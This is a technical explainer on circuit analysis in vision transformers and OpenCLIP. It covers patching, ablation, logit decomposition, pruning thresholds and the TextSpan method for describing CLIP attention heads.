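# Circuit analysis of vision transformers and contrastive image-text models such as OpenCLIP

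## Vision transformers, CLIP and the idea of a circuit

Circuit analysis tries to find which internal parts of a trained neural network, joined by which connections, produce a given behaviour, such as recognising a zebra in a photograph. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer what neural networks compute. Most work in that field has dealt with language models, but much of its current work on computer vision concerns vision transformers. Some of these are classifiers trained on labelled images. Others, such as OpenAI's CLIP and its open reproduction OpenCLIP, learn to match images with captions. The two kinds share almost all of their architecture, so differences between their circuits should come mainly from the training objective and the data.

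### One image through a vision transformer

The transformer began as an architecture for machine translation. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied it to images with as few changes as possible. A transformer works on a sequence of vectors called tokens. Each token stands for a word or part of a word in a language model, and for a square piece of the image in a vision transformer (ViT).

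A vision transformer cuts an image into patches. For example, an image of 224 × 224 pixels cut into patches of 16 × 16 gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches, each with 768 colour values. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector, the patch token. The model then adds a position embedding, a learned vector specific to each place in the sequence. At the start of training these embeddings carry no information about the image's two-dimensional layout, so the network has to learn which patches are neighbours. An extra learned vector, the class token, goes at the front of the sequence, bringing it to 197 tokens. The class token starts out the same for every image, gathers information from the patches as it passes through the network, and usually supplies the model's output.

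These tokens pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention block and an MLP block (a multilayer perceptron, which is a small two-step network). If $Z^{l}$ stands for all the tokens after layer $l$, the update is

$$\hat{Z}^{l} = Z^{l-1} + \mathrm{MSA}^{l}(\mathrm{LN}(Z^{l-1})), \qquad Z^{l} = \hat{Z}^{l} + \mathrm{MLP}^{l}(\mathrm{LN}(\hat{Z}^{l})),$$

where MSA is multi-head self-attention and LN is layer normalisation. The plus signs matter most for circuit analysis. A block never overwrites a token; it adds a vector to it. The running sum is the residual stream, and after the last layer it equals the starting vectors plus everything that every block wrote along the way. Researchers can therefore take the final state apart again and ask where each piece came from.

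An attention block consists of several heads working in parallel. For each token, a head computes weights over all the tokens, which sum to one, and outputs a weighted sum of transformed tokens. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) writes the output of one head at the class token as $\sum_{i} \alpha_i W_{VO} z_i$. The weights $\alpha_i$ determine which patches the head draws on, and the fixed matrix $W_{VO}$ determines what information it takes from them. The MLP block processes each token separately. It expands the token's vector into a wide hidden layer, whose units are the neurons, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back to the original dimension.

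Only attention moves information between patches. In *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, Murphy (2026) trained a small ViT without attention, which reached 69.2% accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, against 78.2% for the unmodified model. Patches that "vote" independently can therefore reach most of the unmodified model's accuracy. This does not show that an ordinary ViT classifies images by such voting, because Murphy trained the attention-free model separately, and both models averaged over patches instead of using a class token.

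The residual stream is an exact sum of contributions, but the input to each block is not, because layer normalisation first shifts and rescales each token vector to a standard mean and spread. Another normalisation follows the final layer. The scaling factor depends on the whole vector, so the weight of any one contribution depends on all the others.

Model names give size and patch width, so ViT-B/16 is the Base model with 16-pixel patches. Base has 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and 86 million parameters. Large (L) has 24 layers, 16 heads per layer and 307 million parameters, and Huge (H) has 32 layers, 16 heads per layer and 632 million parameters.

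### Labels, captions or neither

Supervised training is the oldest method. People label each image with one class, a classification head (a learned linear layer in the simplest case) turns the final class token into one score per class, and training raises the score of the right class relative to the rest. The standard ImageNet set has about 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that ViTs trained on that amount of data were a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size, but matched or beat them after training on 14 to 300 million images. The objective favors any feature that helps separate the listed classes. If a photograph is labeled "zebra", the fence behind the animal is useful for training only to the extent that it helps distinguish zebras from other classes.

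CLIP replaces the label with a caption. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet and trained two encoders together, one for images and one for text. Each ends in a linear projection into a shared space, and the resulting vectors are the image embedding and the text embedding. Given a batch of $N$ pairs, let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity (the dot product of the two vectors after scaling both to length one) between image $i$ and text $j$. The loss is

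$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right].$$

The first term is small when image $i$ matches its own caption better than the other captions in the batch, and the second is small when caption $i$ matches its own image better than the other images. The temperature $\tau$, which the model also learns, sets how strongly the loss penalises wrong pairs that score almost as high as the correct one. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each image was compared with 32,767 wrong captions. They had first trained a model to predict the captions word by word, but it learned to recognise ImageNet classes three times more slowly than a baseline that predicted only which words occur. The contrastive loss was four times as efficient as that baseline.

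Captions mention places, colours, numbers of people and the text on signs, so an image encoder can lower this loss by representing far more than object classes. The trained model can also classify images zero-shot, without further training, by comparing them with sentences that contain class names. CLIP's ViT is nearly the same as the original, with one additional layer normalisation before the first layer.

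Self-supervised training uses no labels or captions. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced DINO, in which two copies of one network receive different crops of the same image. The "student" gets all the crops, while the "teacher" gets only two large ones. Each copy turns its class token into a probability distribution over a set of arbitrary output dimensions, and the student learns to reproduce the teacher's distribution for a different crop by minimising $-\sum p_t \log p_s$. The teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's. Both networks could satisfy this loss by producing the same output for every image, so Caron and colleagues subtract a running mean from the teacher's outputs and sharpen them to prevent this. The class token's attention in the last layer traced the outlines of objects more clearly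 than in supervised ViTs. Images of the same class also had similar enough representations that comparing each ImageNet test image with its nearest labelled training images classified 78.3% of them correctly.

*DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) added a second, patch-level loss. The method hides some patches from the student, which must then match the teacher's output for those patches. *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026) describes the whole objective as alignment of class tokens plus masked refinement of patches. The 142 million training images came without text, but human choices still affected the selection because the pipeline picked web images that resembled those in curated collections such as ImageNet. *DINOv3* (Siméoni and colleagues, 2025) scaled up the recipe and addressed the tendency of patch-level features to deteriorate over long training.

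The self-supervised models are awkward for circuit analysis because they produce neither class scores nor anything that can be compared with text. A researcher has to attach a classifier, or choose some other measure, before asking which parts of the model recognise zebras.

### Why researchers use OpenCLIP

OpenAI published CLIP's weights but kept the training data private. OpenCLIP is open-source code for training such models, and the name also covers the models trained with it. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) used OpenCLIP to train ViTs of several sizes on public data from the non-profit LAION, including LAION-2B, which has 2.3 billion English image-text pairs. The paper's ViT-L/14 reached 75.2% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 75.5% for OpenAI's model of the same architecture.

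Open weights let researchers read and change every internal activation. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) built the toolkit *Prisma* for this purpose, and it gives access to more than 75 vision and video transformers, including OpenCLIP models. Open training data also lets researchers look for the origin of a behaviour. For instance, *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) examined LAION-2B to explain why CLIP models respond to writing in images.

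Still, OpenCLIP is not interchangeable with OpenAI's CLIP. The two ViT-L/14 models nearly tie on ImageNet, but on the COCO benchmark OpenCLIP's ranked the correct image in the top five for 71.1% of captions, compared with 61.1% for OpenAI's. Cherti and colleagues suspect that the training data explains the gap. The models are also not fully independent, because LAION used OpenAI's CLIP to filter the 2 billion image-text pairs. Finding the same head or circuit in both is therefore weaker evidence of a general pattern than finding it in two unrelated models.

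LAION withdrew LAION-5B, the parent collection, in December 2023 after the Stanford Internet Observatory found links to suspected child sexual abuse material in it (LAION, 2024). In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with 5.5 billion pairs. This version is a subset of the original, so it is close but not identical to the data that earlier OpenCLIP models were trained on.

### From InceptionV1 to a formal definition

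The idea of a circuit came from research on vision models. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a convolutional network (one that slides small learned filters across the image), and argued that the connections between neurons contain meaningful algorithms. Their essay, *Zoom In*, opened a series in the online journal Distill, which presented it as early-stage, exploratory research. *Zoom In* claimed that networks contain meaningful features, that meaningful circuits link them, and that both recur across networks. Comparing supervised, self-supervised and contrastive models tests the last claim, called universality.

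Researchers then applied the idea to language models. In 2022, Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the correct completion is "Mary". They used path patching, which changes the signal along one chosen path and leaves the rest of the network alone (*Unboxing the Black Box*, 2025). A year later, Conmy and colleagues automated the search for circuits with an algorithm called ACDC. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes it as repeatedly removing the connections with the smallest measured effect on the output.

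That line of work supplied the definition that Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, brought back to vision transformers. They treat the model as a directed graph. The nodes are components, such as attention heads and MLP blocks. An edge from one node to a later one stands for what the first writes into the residual stream and the second reads. A circuit is a subset $E_C$ of all the edges $E$, and it is faithful for a task if

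$$M(E) - M(E_C) \le \varepsilon,$$

where $M$ measures performance, for instance accuracy, and $\varepsilon$ is the loss one is willing to accept. By this definition the full model is always a faithful circuit of itself. The condition only says something when the circuit is also small.

Many studies identify only which whole components matter, not which edges between them do. A list of components is easier to obtain, but it does not show how information travels between them. Removing a head that serves several behaviours also damages all of them, whereas an edge can be removed while keeping the head. *APP* (2025) notes that nodes can also be finer than a head, down to the separate query, key and value vectors from which a head computes its attention weights and output.

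Researchers can also build circuits from learned features, which are directions in the activations that ideally each represent one concept. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers train a sparse autoencoder, which approximates an activation as a sum of a few features, or a transcoder, which approximates an MLP block's output using a few features. The circuit then connects these features, and its quality depends on how well the autoencoder or transcoder reproduces the original activations or outputs.

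### Removing a part, or swapping it

One way to test whether a component matters is to remove its output and see how the model's output changes. Setting the component's output to zero is crude, since later layers may never have received such an input in training. Mean-ablation instead replaces the output with its average over a dataset, which removes what was specific to the image and keeps the constant part.

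Activation patching uses two runs, one on a clean input, such as a photograph of a zebra, and one on a corrupted input that lacks the relevant information. The researcher copies an activation from one run into the other and measures how the output changes. In *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* (2024), Joseph found that patching a single head of an ImageNet classifier (head 4 in layer 11) at the class token flipped the prediction from "tabby cat" to "Border collie". The head can therefore decide the outcome in that case. Joseph lists two open problems: whether the head does the same for other pictures of cats and dogs, and what the full circuit looks like.

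The same technique tests a whole circuit. In the version that Żukowska and colleagues use, a component $v$ receives

$$\mathrm{in}_v = \sum_{u}\left[\, i_{uv}\, r_u(x) + (1 - i_{uv})\, r_u(\tilde{x}) \,\right],$$

where $r_u$ is what an earlier component $u$ writes, $x$ is the clean image and $\tilde{x}$ the corrupted one. The switch $i_{uv}$ is 1 for edges inside the circuit and 0 for all others, so that only the circuit carries the zebra. Testing edges one at a time takes a great many runs. Attribution patching therefore estimates the effects from gradients, with two forward passes and one backward pass in total.

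What an intervention measures depends on where the change is allowed to spread. Suppose an early head responds to stripes. Its own vector, which stays in the residual stream to the end, raises the zebra score by 0.2 compared with the head's average output. A later MLP block reads that vector and, because of it, writes something that raises the score by another 1.5. If we mean-ablate the head for all later components, the score drops by 1.7. If we replace its output only in the final sum, while the MLP block goes on reading the original, the score drops by 0.2. The 0.2 is the head's direct effect and the 1.5 its indirect effect. (The numbers are invented and ignore layer normalisation.)

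A component's direct effect can badly understate how much the model depends on it. Gandelsman and colleagues mean-ablated the direct effects of all the MLP blocks in an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, and zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 70.22% to 67.04%. This small drop doesn't show that the model hardly needs its MLP blocks, because the attention layers still received their outputs.

### What makes images harder

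Activation patching works best when the two inputs differ in only one respect. This is easy to arrange in text, because replacing "Mary" with "Anna" still leaves an ordinary sentence, usually of the same length. It is harder with images, because an object such as a zebra covers many image patches. Replacing the zebra with a grey rectangle produces an unusual image, so a drop in the score might reflect the rectangle as much as the missing animal. Żukowska and colleagues use images in which a segmentation model has cut out the object and an inpainting model has filled the hole with plausible background. This is probably the best available method for object classes, but the result depends partly on how well the inpainting worked.

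The number of tokens is another obstacle. Circuit studies of language models tend to use short sentences in which each position has a known role, even though the models can handle longer sequences than a ViT does. An image at 224 pixels gives 197 tokens with 16-pixel patches and 785 with 8-pixel patches, and an object such as a zebra may appear anywhere among them. There are also more attention connections to examine. In a language model such as GPT-2, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, whereas in a ViT every token can attend to every other. ViT-B/16 therefore has 197 × 197 attention weights in each of its 144 heads, or about 5.6 million for a single image.

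There is also no fixed vocabulary for naming what a patch token represents. In Joseph's example, a yellow patch on a goldfinch might represent "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal". ImageNet's 1,000 class names serve as a makeshift dictionary for classifiers, and CLIP's text encoder provides a much larger one.

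## How a class score is read out: classification heads and image-text dot products

To find which parts of a model recognise a zebra, a researcher needs a number that measures how strongly the model predicts "zebra". The usual choice is the logit, a class's score before conversion to a probability. Supervised classifiers and CLIP models both compute the logit from the final class token, but their formulas differ enough that the same ablation can lower a class's score in one and raise it in the other.

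### The two formulas

Let $z$ be the class token after the last layer, and let $h = \mathrm{LN}(z)$ be the same vector after the final layer normalisation. A supervised ViT with a linear head gives class $c$ the logit

$$\ell_c = w_c \cdot h + b_c.$$

Training sets the weight vector $w_c$ and the bias $b_c$. The logit depends on the angle between $w_c$ and $h$ and on the lengths of both, so the same evidence changes the logit more for a class with a longer weight vector. The bias adds the same amount for every image.

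CLIP has no $w_c$. It multiplies $h$ by a projection matrix $P$ to get the image embedding $v = Ph$, and it takes the text embedding $t_c$ of a sentence that names the class. The logit is

$$\ell_c = \frac{1}{\tau}\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}\cdot\frac{t_c}{\|t_c\|}.$$

This score is the cosine similarity from the contrastive loss, divided by the same temperature $\tau$. The model learns the multiplier $1/\tau$, which Radford and colleagues capped at 100, and people often call the multiplier the temperature. At 100, a difference of 0.05 between two cosines becomes a difference of 5 in the logits, which gives odds of about 148 to 1. Without the multiplier, the odds would be 1.05 to 1. The temperature doesn't change which class scores highest, so anyone who needs only the top class can leave it out. Gandelsman and colleagues, for instance, pick the class whose text has the highest cosine similarity with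 the image.

Apart from the common factor $1/\tau$, CLIP's formula is a linear head with unit-length weight vectors and no bias, applied to the unit-length image embedding. Radford and colleagues similarly described the text encoder as a network that generates a classifier's weights from text. The weight vectors have equal length only in the shared space. At the class token, the weight vector for class $c$ is $P^{\top}t_c/\|t_c\|$, whose length varies between classes because $P$ stretches some directions more than others.

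The class vectors depend only on text, so a researcher can compute them once and treat them as constants. A circuit in the image encoder therefore leaves out whatever the text encoder did to turn "zebra" into a vector.

### Class names as weights

The weights of a zero-shot classifier depend on how the class names are worded. A bare class name is often a poor description, because "crane" could be a bird or a machine and captions on the internet are rarely single words. Researchers therefore put the name into a template, such as "An image of a {class}", which Gandelsman and colleagues used. Radford and colleagues found that "A photo of a {label}." raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points over bare names. Averaging each class's text embeddings over 80 templates added another 3.5 points.

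The image encoder's heads and MLP blocks write the same vectors for a given photograph whichever text template the researcher uses, but each head's contribution to the "zebra" score changes because the template changes the direction that represents "zebra". Żukowska and colleagues use the text "mouse, computer mouse" for one class and "wild boar, boar, Sus scrofa" for another. A circuit for "mouse" found this way is a circuit for that particular string, and repeating the search with other wordings would show how much of the circuit depends on the string.

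Accuracy also depends on the list of candidate classes. In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied how an OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 recognises abstract ideas such as "angry" in icons. Given a list of 100 candidate concepts for each set of images, the model ranked the right concept first for 74.3% of the images and in the top ten for 95.7%. The full dataset has 1,355 concepts, and with a longer list, more wrong concepts could outrank the right one, even if the activations were identical.

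Image and text embeddings also sit in different regions of the shared space, which researchers call the modality gap. The cosine similarity between an image and its own caption is usually far below 1. The contrastive loss allows this because it depends only on the differences between similarities, so adding the same amount to every image-text similarity leaves the loss unchanged.

The gap affects how to read a component's contribution. Write each unit-length class vector as $m + r_c$, where $m$ is the average over all classes and $r_c$ is what distinguishes class $c$. For a unit-length image embedding $u$, the cosine is then

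$$u\cdot m + u\cdot r_c.$$

The first term is the same for every class, so a component that writes along $m$ raises the scores for "zebra", "teapot" and "freight car" by the same amount. A positive dot product with the text "zebra" is therefore weak evidence that a component has anything to do with zebras.

Image embeddings can be split in a similar way. If $n$ is the average image embedding, every image's score for class $c$ includes the fixed amount $n\cdot(m + r_c)$, plus a part specific to that image. The fixed amount acts as a bias for each class, even though CLIP's formula has no bias term. Mean-ablation leaves this amount in place.

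### Scores for models without class names

For DINO and DINOv2, the researcher must supply the class vectors. The most familiar method is to freeze the model and train a linear head on labelled images, so the class score has the same formula as in a supervised model. However, the encoder was never trained to distinguish those classes, and the new head will use any direction that separates them.

Ding and colleagues wanted scores for DINOv2 that resembled CLIP's, and tried two substitutes for the text embedding. One is a prototype, the average image embedding over the reference images $D_c$ of a class:

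$$\bar v_c = \frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{x\in D_c} v(x), \qquad \ell_c(x) = \cos\big(v(x), \bar v_c\big).$$

The other uses transcoder features. For each class, Ding and colleagues select the features most strongly associated with it, add up those features' outputs for the image, and take the cosine similarity between that sum and the image embedding.

Both constructions have drawbacks. A prototype includes the concept itself and everything else the reference images share, such as a common background or drawing style. The feature-based vector changes from image to image, and it is built from the same kind of features that the circuit will contain, so some of those features will look important because of how the vector was built. The two constructions gave similar pictures of how importance spreads across the layers, which is reassuring.

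Ding and colleagues found that DINOv2's circuits relied less than CLIP's on text-related features when an icon contained writing, and they attribute this to DINOv2's training without captions. That is plausible, but the difference could also arise because CLIP's class vectors came from text and DINOv2's from images. Using image prototypes for CLIP too would separate the effect of training from the effect of the read-out.

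*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) compares a supervised ViT-B/16, a DINOv2 ViT-B/14 and a CLIP ViT-B/16 with one class-score formula. The paper does not explain where DINOv2's logits come from, but the most likely source is the linear ImageNet heads that Meta released with the model.

Some circuit analyses don't need a class score. The same paper also traces what drives one internal feature, such as a curve detector in the fourth layer, by using the feature's activation in place of a logit. Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, start from neurons whose response to an image ranks in the top 1% across all images, then follow their effects forward through the network. Such methods apply to self-supervised models without an added classifier, but they show how the model builds up a concept, not whether it uses that concept to choose a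 class.

### Splitting a logit into one term per component

Write the residual-stream sum at the class token as $z = \sum_k r_k$, with one term for the starting vector and one per component. Layer normalisation stands between that sum and the logit. Gandelsman and colleagues deal with it by rewriting the normalisation as a scaling and a shift. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of $z$, and $s = \sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}$ with a tiny constant $\epsilon$ that prevents division by zero, then

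$$\mathrm{LN}(z) = \frac{\gamma}{s}\odot z + \Big(\beta - \frac{\mu\gamma}{s}\Big).$$

Here $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, the same for every image, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Only $\mu$ and $s$ depend on the image. The researcher runs the model once, records those two numbers and holds them fixed. The supervised logit then splits exactly:

$$\ell_c = \sum_k \frac{w_c\cdot(\gamma\odot r_k)}{s} + w_c\cdot\Big(\beta - \frac{\mu\gamma}{s}\Big) + b_c.$$

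Each term in the sum is one component's direct effect on class $c$, before any comparison with the component's average output. For CLIP, the same equation holds with $w_c$ replaced by $P^{\top}t_c/(\tau\,\|v\|\,\|t_c\|)$ and without $b_c$. The length $\|v\|$ of the image embedding must also be recorded for each image. The normalisations inside earlier layers do not need to be recorded, because the sum uses only each block's output, regardless of how the block computed it.

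The shift doesn't belong to any single component, so how to divide it is a convention. Gandelsman and colleagues divide it equally among all the attention terms, one for each combination of layer, head and token. A ViT-B/16 has 12 × 12 × 197 = 28,368 of these, so each gets a very small share. One could instead subtract from each $r_k$ the mean of its own entries, since these means add up to $\mu$. Both methods give the same logit, although the individual terms differ slightly.

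### When removing a component raises a score

The split describes the scores as they stood in one run. If the researcher removes a component and recomputes the length of the vector, everything else changes scale. Take a model with a two-dimensional final vector and two components. Component A writes (0.6, 0.3) and component B writes (0.2, 0.5), so the sum is (0.8, 0.8). The class vectors are (1, 0) for "cat" and (0.8, 0.6) for "dog", both of length one. Leaving out layer normalisation, the bias and the temperature gives these scores:

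| | Linear, A and B | Linear, A only | Cosine, A and B | Cosine, A only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| dog | 1.12 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| dog minus cat | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.09 |

B adds 0.20 to the linear score for "cat" and 0.46 to the score for "dog", so on balance it is evidence for "dog". Removing B lowers the linear score for "cat" by 0.20, but it raises the cosine with "cat" because the remaining vector points closer to the direction of "cat".

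A single class score can mislead under either formula. If we look only at the linear score for "cat", B appears to support "cat". If we look only at the cosine for "dog", B appears to hardly matter, because removing it lowers the cosine only from 0.990 to 0.984, even though B supplied most of the lead "dog" had over "cat". Removing B shrinks that lead under both formulas, which correctly shows that B favors "dog".

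Removing a component can also change the difference between the two cosines when the component carries no evidence about either class. Suppose a component C writes a vector of length one along a third axis, perpendicular to both class vectors. C makes the total vector longer, which shrinks the lead in cosine from 0.28 to 0.21, so removing C would seem to help "dog". A researcher can avoid this by dividing by the vector's length from the original run, which measures direct effects on a fixed scale, or by recording only which class scores highest, since rescaling the image embedding cannot change the order of the classes. Supervised models have the same problem whenever the final layer normalisation recomputes its scale after an ablation.

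For most questions about a class, it is better to measure the difference between its score and a plausible rival's, holding the scale fixed when measuring direct effects. To find out what the altered model would do, the researcher should recompute the scale and report the predictions too.

### What circuit studies measure

Published studies use several measures, and their numbers are not interchangeable.

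| Measure | Definition | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot accuracy | Share of images for which the right class scores highest | Gandelsman and colleagues | Ignores changes that leave the winner in place |
| Target logit | $\ell_c$ | Żukowska and colleagues, for selecting edges | Includes evidence that all classes share |
| Target logit minus mean logit | $\ell_c - \frac{1}{C}\sum_j \ell_j$ over $C$ classes | *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* | Does not single out the closest rival |
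| Probability, as negative log-likelihood | $-\log\big(e^{\ell_c}/\sum_j e^{\ell_j}\big)$ | Ding and colleagues | Depends on the temperature and the list of classes |

Accuracy is the easiest measure to interpret, but it can hide changes in individual predictions. When Ding and colleagues replaced all 12 MLP blocks of their OpenCLIP model with transcoders, accuracy on the icons fell only from 74.3% to 72.9%, but the top prediction changed for almost 10% of the images. Some correct answers must have become wrong, while some wrong answers became correct or changed to a different wrong answer.

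Subtracting the mean logit removes the term $u\cdot m$, and so removes the effect of any component that raises every class equally. This subtraction works less well for fine distinctions. A component that separates animals from vehicles will raise the "tabby cat" logit well above the mean of ImageNet's 1,000 classes without helping the model tell a tabby from a Persian cat.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* then turns its measure $m$ into a fraction,

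$$\frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{empty circuit})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{empty circuit})}.$$

A constant multiplier such as $1/\tau$ cancels here, which makes it easier to compare a CLIP model with a supervised one.

Probabilities are much more sensitive to the multiplier. In the cat and dog example, removing B cuts the lead in cosine from 0.28 to 0.09. With a multiplier of 100, the probability of "dog" stays above 0.999, so it hardly changes even though two thirds of the lead is gone. It falls from 0.57 to 0.52 when the multiplier is 1.

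The formula that Ding and colleagues print for CLIP's probabilities has no temperature, but their results suggest that the experiments either multiplied the scores or used embeddings that did not have unit length. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so without a multiplier no intervention could raise the negative log-likelihood by more than 4, however many classes there are. An increase close to 4 would require the right class's cosine to fall from 1 to −1 while every other class's rose from −1 to 1. Yet disturbing the features in their circuits raised the negative log-likelihood by as much as 3.40 on average.

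### Pruning thresholds in ViT-B and OpenCLIP

The missing multiplier probably also explains why Żukowska and colleagues use much smaller thresholds for OpenCLIP than for a supervised ViT. Their method removes connections between components and keeps those whose removal has a large enough effect on what they call the target logit difference, with a separate threshold for each class. For a supervised ViT-B, the thresholds range from 0.0164 for "miniature poodle" to 0.0715 for "garbage truck", with a median of 0.045. For an OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, they range from 0.000457 to 0.001, and most are near the low end.

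The typical thresholds therefore differ by a factor of about 100, which is also the cap on CLIP's multiplier. Żukowska and colleagues compute OpenCLIP's logits as the dot product of the image and text embeddings and mention no temperature, which is consistent with the logits being unscaled cosines.

Their tests of another measure point the same way. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the model's whole probability distribution over classes before and after a change. If an edit changes logit $i$ by a small amount $a_i$, and $p_i$ is the probability of class $i$, the divergence is approximately

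$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i\,(a_i - \bar a)^2, \qquad \bar a = \sum_i p_i a_i.$$

KL divergence depends approximately on the squares of small changes in the logits, so logits that are 100 times smaller should give divergences roughly 10,000 times smaller. The highest KL thresholds that Żukowska and colleagues tried were 0.2 for ViT-B and 0.00002 for OpenCLIP, a factor of 10,000. For the target logit difference, the highest thresholds were 0.1 and 0.001, a factor of 100.

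This is an inference, since Żukowska and colleagues do not state the scaling. They also tuned the thresholds so that circuits kept more than 80% of the model's performance, and part of the gap between thresholds could reflect how evidence is spread across each model's connections. In any case, a threshold of 0.0005 for OpenCLIP is not a hundred times more lenient than one of 0.05 for ViT-B.

The paper never specifies what is subtracted in the "target logit difference". In studies of language models, a logit difference is usually the score of the right answer minus that of a particular wrong one, such as "Mary" minus "John". Here it more likely means the change in the target class's own logit when a connection is removed, because the circuits for single classes have no designated wrong class to compare against, and the gradient-based methods used for comparison use the target logit alone.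 The paper is also inconsistent about the direction of the test. The main text removes a connection when doing so has little effect, whereas the appendix keeps connections below the threshold and prunes those above it. Only the main text's version makes sense for finding important connections.

Żukowska and colleagues prefer this measure to KL divergence because it is a single number aligned with the model's decision boundary, and because most vision classifiers lack the fixed dictionary of tokens that language models assign probabilities to. If the measure is indeed the change in one logit, the first reason holds only in part, because a decision boundary lies between two classes. The second reason applies better to CLIP, where the researcher chooses the classes, than to a ViT-B with 1,000 fixed classes. A stronger argument is that KL divergence penalises irrelevant changes. For example,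 a circuit for "zebra" need not preserve the model's relative scores for "fireboat" and "gondola".

They select circuits with one measure and test the finished circuits with another, classification accuracy, so a circuit cannot pass just by doing well on the first. However, the test images for a single-class circuit all show the target class, so a zebra circuit that favoured "zebra" for every image would also get perfect accuracy.

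## What CLIP's attention heads write into the image embedding

Each component's share of a CLIP logit comes from a vector that the component adds to the image embedding. Researchers can compare that vector with any text, not only class names. Gandelsman and colleagues used this to describe in words what individual heads of OpenCLIP contribute, and most later work on CLIP's heads builds on their method.

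### A sum over layers, heads and patches

The image embedding $v$ is the sum of what the starting class token, the attention heads and the MLP blocks contribute:

$$v = P[Z^0]_{\mathrm{cls}} + \sum_{l,h,i} c_{l,h,i} + \sum_l P[\mathrm{MLP}^l]_{\mathrm{cls}}, \qquad c_{l,h,i} = P\,\alpha_i^{l,h}\,W_{VO}^{l,h}\,z_i^{l-1}.$$

Here $h$ indexes the heads, the subscript "cls" denotes the class token, and $P$ includes the final layer normalisation. The term $c_{l,h,i}$ is what token $i$ contributes to the image embedding through head $h$ of layer $l$. A ViT-L/14 has 98,688 such terms. Summing them over tokens gives the contribution of one head, and summing over layers and heads gives that of one token.

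To find out which terms matter, Gandelsman and colleagues mean-ablated direct effects and measured zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. Ablating the direct effects of all the MLP blocks lowered accuracy from 75.25% to 74.12% in ViT-L/14 and from 77.95% to 76.30% in ViT-H/14. Ablating those of every attention layer except the last four also changed accuracy little, but ablating the last four as well reduced it drastically. Nearly all of the direct effect therefore comes from the last four attention layers, which contain 64 of ViT-L's 384 heads. The decomposition leaves out the indirect effects of the earlier layers and the MLP blocks.

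### Which patches a score comes from

The dot product of each token's contribution with a text embedding gives a heatmap showing where in the image the evidence for that text comes from. Gandelsman and colleagues used these heatmaps to segment images. For an image of a given class, they computed the heatmap for the class name and subtracted the average heatmap over all ImageNet classes, which removes evidence that every class shares. They then labeled the patches above a threshold as the object.

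On 4,276 ImageNet images with hand-drawn outlines, this method classified 75.21% of pixels correctly as object or background. The best earlier heatmap method in the comparison reached 70.27%, and raw attention weights reached 65.67%. Unlike attention weights, the decomposition also reflects what a head extracts from each patch, which probably explains much of the gap.

A patch token in a late layer has gathered information from other patches, so its contribution reflects more than its own square of the image. The segmentation scores suggest that patch tokens still mostly represent their own part of the image, at least for objects.

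The same heatmaps work for single heads. In one photograph, a location head wrote most strongly along the direction described as "Photo taken in Paris, France", and this contribution came from the patches showing the Eiffel Tower.

### How TextSpan describes a head

A head's contribution changes from image to image. TextSpan, the algorithm that Gandelsman and colleagues introduced, looks for a small set of texts whose directions account for as much of that variation as possible. If $c_k$ is the head's contribution for image $k$ and $c_{\mathrm{avg}}$ is its average over $K$ images, the variance that a set of texts $\mathcal{T}$ explains is

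$$V(\mathcal{T}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\|\mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal{T}}(c_k - c_{\mathrm{avg}})\big\|^2,$$

where $\mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal{T}}$ keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the span of the text embeddings. No formula gives the best set directly, so TextSpan picks one text at a time:

1. Run many images through the model and collect the head's contribution for each.
2. Encode a large pool of candidate texts, and keep only the part of each text embedding that lies in the space spanned by the head's contributions.
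3. Take the dot product of every text with every contribution, and choose the text whose dot products vary most across images.
4. Subtract the chosen text's direction from all the contributions and all the remaining texts.
5. Return to step 3 until the set has the desired size.

Suppose a head writes two-dimensional vectors, and its contributions for four images are (2, 1), (−2, 1), (2, −1) and (−2, −1). The pool contains "red" at (1, 0), "crimson" at (0.9, 0.1) and "square" at (0.3, 0.7). The dot products with "red" have a variance of 4, against 3.25 for "crimson" and 0.85 for "square", so TextSpan picks "red". Subtracting the direction of "red" leaves "crimson" at (0, 0.1) and "square" at (0, 0.7). Their variances are then 0.01 and 0.49, so TextSpan picks "square" next, even though "crimson" had the higher variance in the first round.

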